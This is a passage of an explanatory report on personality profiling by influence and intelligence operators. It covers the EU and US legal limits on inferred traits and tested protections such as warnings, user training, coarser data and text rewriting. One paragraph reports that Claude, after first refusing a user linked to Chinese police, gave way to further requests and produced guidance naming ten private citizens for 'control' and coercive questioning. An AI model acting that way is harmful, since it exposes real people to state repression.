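None of these accounts mentions Big Five scores or a personality questionnaire. The Iranian dossiers and the GoLaxy profiles are the most likely to have included either, since the published descriptions leave out most of their contents. People who write threat reports mainly want to identify attackers and protect victims, so they might not mention that an attacker had used a particular personality model. Its absence from the reports is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses it.

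The stronger evidence is that the operators' profiles, when the reports describe them in detail, usually contain facts such as a person's debts, relatives, job, political allegiance or past scandals. The Chinese reports on religious leaders used a standard term for leverage, *zhuashou*, which Anthropic also translates as "grab handles".

Such facts are useful partly because they suggest what to do. A recruiter who learns that someone needs money can offer to pay them. High neuroticism is harder to act on, because it might mean that a threat would frighten the person into cooperating, or that they would be too nervous to be a reliable informant.

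Practical weaknesses are also easier to establish than personality traits. Someone who writes in a group chat that they can't pay the rent probably has money problems, while a trait predicted from the same messages would be much less certain. A recruiter can check for money problems by offering a small payment, but has no comparable way to check a neuroticism score during a conversation.

Even accurate trait scores might add little, since ads matched to measured traits did at best slightly better than ordinary ones. A person's need for money or fear for a relative seems likely to matter much more than the style of a message, although no case report includes a measurement of this.

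Traits could still help someone choose among people with the same practical weakness. Of 1,000 people in debt, some would accept a suspicious payment and others would report it, partly, perhaps, because of personality. An operator with enough past attempts could check whether traits were linked to acceptance. None of the reports describes anyone doing so, and a record of who had accepted similar offers before would probably predict who would accept better than a trait score.

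AI seems to have changed the scale of this work more than its aims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the criminals and other actors it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. Spies and swindlers looked for debts and family ties long before language models existed, but a person had to read the letters or listen to the calls. In the Chinese operation against religious groups, one person with Claude did work that would previously have required a team of analysts. An agency can therefore profile people who would never have been worth an analyst's time.

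A scammer can misjudge many targets and waste only a few messages on each, but when a security agency misjudges someone, that person suffers the consequences. In another case described by Anthropic, Claude first refused to help a user linked to the Chinese police with a report on suppressing unrest. After further requests, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", with categories that included coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say what happened to them.

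## Legal limits and tested protections

European data protection law covers both statements in stolen chats, such as the writer saying they are in debt, and guesses based on those chats, such as how neurotic the writer is. But it gives extra protection only to certain kinds of information, and personality is not one of them.

### Inferred traits in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers any information about an identifiable person. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that such information includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, so a neuroticism score is personal data even if it is wrong. The GDPR calls the automatic calculation of such a score "profiling".

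A company that profiles people needs a legal basis, such as their consent, and must show them their data on request. People can always stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing. They also have some protection when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, such as refusing a loan. That protection is weaker if an employee genuinely considers the computer's score before deciding.

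Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that publishing data that can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. A declaration could include the name of the person's partner, which could let a reader deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court reasoned that the stricter rules for sensitive data would lose much of their effect if they didn't cover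 facts that can be inferred this way.

A partner's name makes a deduction about sexual orientation almost certain, while a model that guesses from Facebook Likes may often be wrong. But in a 2023 case involving Meta, the same court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company that predicts sexual orientation from Likes can't avoid the stricter rules by arguing that its predictions are often wrong.

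If the company uses the same Likes to predict openness, only the ordinary rules apply. The stricter rules might apply if the score also revealed something on the list, for example if a company treated high neuroticism as a sign of depression. The 2022 ruling doesn't specify how weak such a link can be. *Special Category Data by Inference*, a legal commentary from Inside Privacy, warns that the ruling's practical implications could be significant.

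The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*, a draft leaked in November 2025 would have narrowed the definition of health data to data that directly reveal someone's health. That would have removed much of the protection for inferred illnesses, but the official proposal left out this change.

The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but EU governments rejected this in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The governments also want to let organisations use sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until the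 European Parliament agrees its own position, so the existing rules still apply in December 2026.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force in July, removed none of the existing prohibitions and added two, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

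The older prohibitions matter more for profiling. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, according to the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An AI persona that tricks a widower out of his savings would probably meet these conditions, but a holiday ad written for extraverts almost certainly wouldn't.

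Another prohibition covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Serious debt could qualify, but high neuroticism alone doesn't appear to. It is less clear whether a court would treat grief or loneliness as part of someone's social situation.

The Act's ban on social scoring explicitly covers "known, inferred or predicted" personality characteristics. An organisation may not score people on such characteristics over time and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate. For example, a landlord might break this rule by rejecting tenants because of personality scores calculated from their dating-app messages. Calculating the scores without treating anyone badly would not break it.

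The Act also prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour that has undergone specific technical processing. A school therefore couldn't use a radar sensor to detect which pupils are sad without a medical or safety reason. Software that estimates employees' moods only from the words in their emails seems to fall outside the prohibition, because it doesn't use biometric data.

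Personality is not an emotion either, so an employer could estimate conscientiousness from wristband data without breaking this rule. If the employer used the estimates for hiring or assigning work, the system would usually count as "high-risk" and have to meet requirements such as human oversight. But the amending law delayed these requirements by 16 months, to December 2027, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

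### Targeted political advertising

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political ads must have collected the data from the people concerned and have their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not use special categories of data for profiling.

These rules would have prohibited much of what Cambridge Analytica planned, because the quiz-takers' friends had not agreed to any political use of their data.

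The regulation doesn't prohibit all personality targeting, though. A party could ask its supporters to take a Big Five test and, with their explicit consent, choose ads to match their scores. This might still be illegal if the scores also revealed political opinions. The regulation is of little use against covert campaigns, since people who run networks of fake accounts are unlikely to ask for consent.

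### Regulators and state law in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has mostly dealt with sensitive data through a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over claims that it had promised to keep users' health information private but shared it with companies such as Facebook for advertising. The shared data included email addresses, which, even without session notes, showed that the people had sought counselling.

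In a case announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics sold characteristics it had inferred from people's movements, including their medical decisions, religious views and political activities. The settlement restricted the company's use of sensitive location data and required it to delete old data, with some exceptions. News of a breach at the company came within weeks of the announcement, and the settlement's deletion requirement did not apply to the hackers' copies.

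To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm. Such harm is easier to show when a company reveals people's visits to an abortion clinic than when it sells their openness scores.

California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. Its examples include psychological trends, attitudes and intelligence, which are closer to a personality score than the GDPR's special categories are. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose such inferences to people who ask, although they don't have to reveal how their algorithms work. But the law exempts many small businesses. A Washington state law protects health information inferred from other data, such as purchases, but it doesn't cover personality in general.

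### When someone already has the data

All these laws work best against an organisation that regulators can identify and fine. A person can ask a shop for the profile it holds on them or tell it to stop profiling them, but can't do the same with an unknown buyer of stealer logs. That buyer has probably broken the law already, so another prohibition may make little difference.

Government agencies are also hard to restrain. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and European regulators have little power over a foreign intelligence service. Even when regulators know which company has the data, an order to delete it may not remove every copy, as the Cambridge Analytica investigation showed.

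The law can help more before a theft than after it. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the data they need and keep it no longer than necessary, which leaves less for thieves to take. Fines may also discourage legitimate businesses from buying stolen data, since an employer is easier to trace and has more to lose than an anonymous fraudster.

### Warning people and training them

A warning can be shown even when a manipulator already has someone's data, but Carrella and colleagues (2025) found that it made no meaningful difference to the persuasive advantage of political ads matched to people's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports three studies, each with several hundred people. Participants rated matched and unmatched ads, and the researchers compared ratings with and without a pop-up warning about targeting.

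The advantage was probably small even without a warning, as it was in the same group's earlier experiments, so a warning could do little to reduce it. The studies also measured how persuasive people found the ads, not how they voted, but they are still evidence against relying on a simple label.

More specific explanations of why people are seeing an ad can make it less effective. The Intercept describes a Harvard study in which people saw the same ad with different explanations. Ads did worse when the explanation revealed a practice that people found unacceptable, such as using data from other websites or inferring things they had not disclosed. The study used product ads, so the results may not apply to political ones. This protection also relies on honest advertisers, since a fraudster won't provide such an explanation.

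Training people to notice targeting has produced better results. In two online experiments with 828 people in total, some participants completed a short questionnaire about one of their own personality traits before trying to identify ads aimed at them. This improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points. The questionnaire helped even when the researchers didn't tell participants their scores, but just reading a description of the trait didn't help.

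The training took participants only a few minutes. But noticing that an ad is targeted may not be enough to resist it, since participants in the warning studies saw a notice about targeting and still found the matched ads more persuasive. Researchers would need to measure whether matched messages affect people less after training.

Frightening people about targeting can also backfire. One experiment randomly assigned 138 university students and employees to watch a frightening video about Facebook advertising, a version that also prompted them to reflect on their own advertising profile, or an unrelated video. The version with reflection produced the most robust changes. The researchers warned that fear alone may lead people to withdraw altogether, which protects their data but leaves them without the service.

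### Keeping less detailed data

Zufferey and colleagues tested coarser data in their wristband study, and their model could no longer predict extraversion from daily figures alone. Daily step totals are enough for an exercise target, but they can't show someone when their heart rate rose or how active they were in the evening. The study didn't measure how much users would miss this detail.

The study had only 204 students, so it could also have missed a weak remaining signal. Showing wristband users only daily totals doesn't protect them from a thief who breaks into the maker's server if the detailed readings are still stored there. The device would have to combine the readings into daily totals before sending them, or the maker would have to delete the originals.

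Making location data less precise does less to prevent identification. The phone study that could single out 95 percent of people from four points also found that uniqueness falls slowly as the data become coarser, roughly with the 1/10 power of resolution. If the data are ten times coarser, the share of people whose trails are unique therefore changes by a factor of about

10^(−1/10) = 0.79.

That would reduce 95 percent to about 75 percent. Location data ten times less precise would be much less useful for finding a nearby restaurant, but most people's trails would still be unique.

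Deleting data sooner limits how many facts a breach can expose, but it may not prevent personality predictions. The German smartphone study used no more than a month of data per person, and language models' predictions from Facebook posts improved little with the longest histories. A company that deleted everything after a month would protect years of someone's travel and purchase records, but a thief could still roughly guess how outgoing that person is.

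### Rewriting text

People can also try to remove clues from their own writing, but they aren't very good at it. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, 240 Americans judged whether a language model could infer personal attributes from short texts and did only slightly better than chance. They then rewrote the texts to prevent the inference and succeeded 28 percent of the time, less often than ChatGPT. Participants most often paraphrased, which was the least effective approach because it usually keeps the revealing information. Replacing details with more general ones worked better.

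Automatic tools can repeat this process. One language model predicts the writer's attributes and another changes the words that revealed them, until the predictions are wrong. Such tools can hide more than ordinary redaction, which left many clues in the ChatGPT histories described earlier.

Hiding information can make a request less useful, though. Someone asking for a good doctor in Lagos can't hide the city and still get a relevant answer. The tests have mostly covered attributes such as age, location and occupation. A person's neuroticism may show in what they worry about across hundreds of messages, so there may be no single phrase to replace. Rewriting has to happen before the text reaches the service, so it can't protect messages already stolen.

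Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that limiting what people type can't fully control what a model infers from the rest. They propose letting users inspect and control those inferences.

### What people want to control

To find out which inferences people would accept, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that analysed users' ChatGPT histories and displayed possible inferences with the messages behind them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States explored the results and rated about 12 inferences each, 215 in total. Participants chose half of these, and the tool selected the others as sensitive.

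Participants were more curious than upset. Their comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77 percent as accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Among inferences that seemed intrusive, comfort averaged 1.74 for the surprising ones and 3.17 for the rest.

Participants considered 166 inferences accurate, but thought 23 of them weren't useful enough for the system to know. One participant, who mainly used ChatGPT for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Others objected to mistakes, such as the system treating a single request as a lasting habit.

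People's comfort also depended on who would use an inference and why. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

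Each question paired a user of the data with a purpose, so the ratings can't separate their effects. Participants might dislike ad targeting just as much if the AI platform did it. Their opinions about personality inferences varied, with no consistent pattern.

Participants wanted to correct false inferences, keep some accurate ones private, and let others expire once a task was over. Several wanted the platform to ask before sharing anything. The researchers suggest showing the evidence for each inference and letting users approve each recipient and purpose. They acknowledge that constant permission requests could become a burden.

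These preferences differ from the GDPR's approach, which gives special protection to information about certain topics. Participants were especially protective of inferences about relationships, many of which wouldn't fall into a special category. They also cared about purpose, which the GDPR does regulate, though a general consent form may not reflect the distinctions they made.

The study is too small to show what ChatGPT users in general want, and its participants were unusually familiar with AI. The Barnum effect may also have inflated their accuracy ratings. They saw the inferences about themselves in a research session where they could keep the results private, and they might have been less curious if they had found the same list in a data breach. Many of the Fitbit wearers in the earlier study worried about someone inferring their personality.

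A control panel for inferences would also give an intruder a ready-made profile, as ChatGPT's saved memories do, but it would include the evidence behind the inferences. Letting entries expire would limit what the intruder could find, but marking an inference as private wouldn't stop someone who had taken over the account from reading it.
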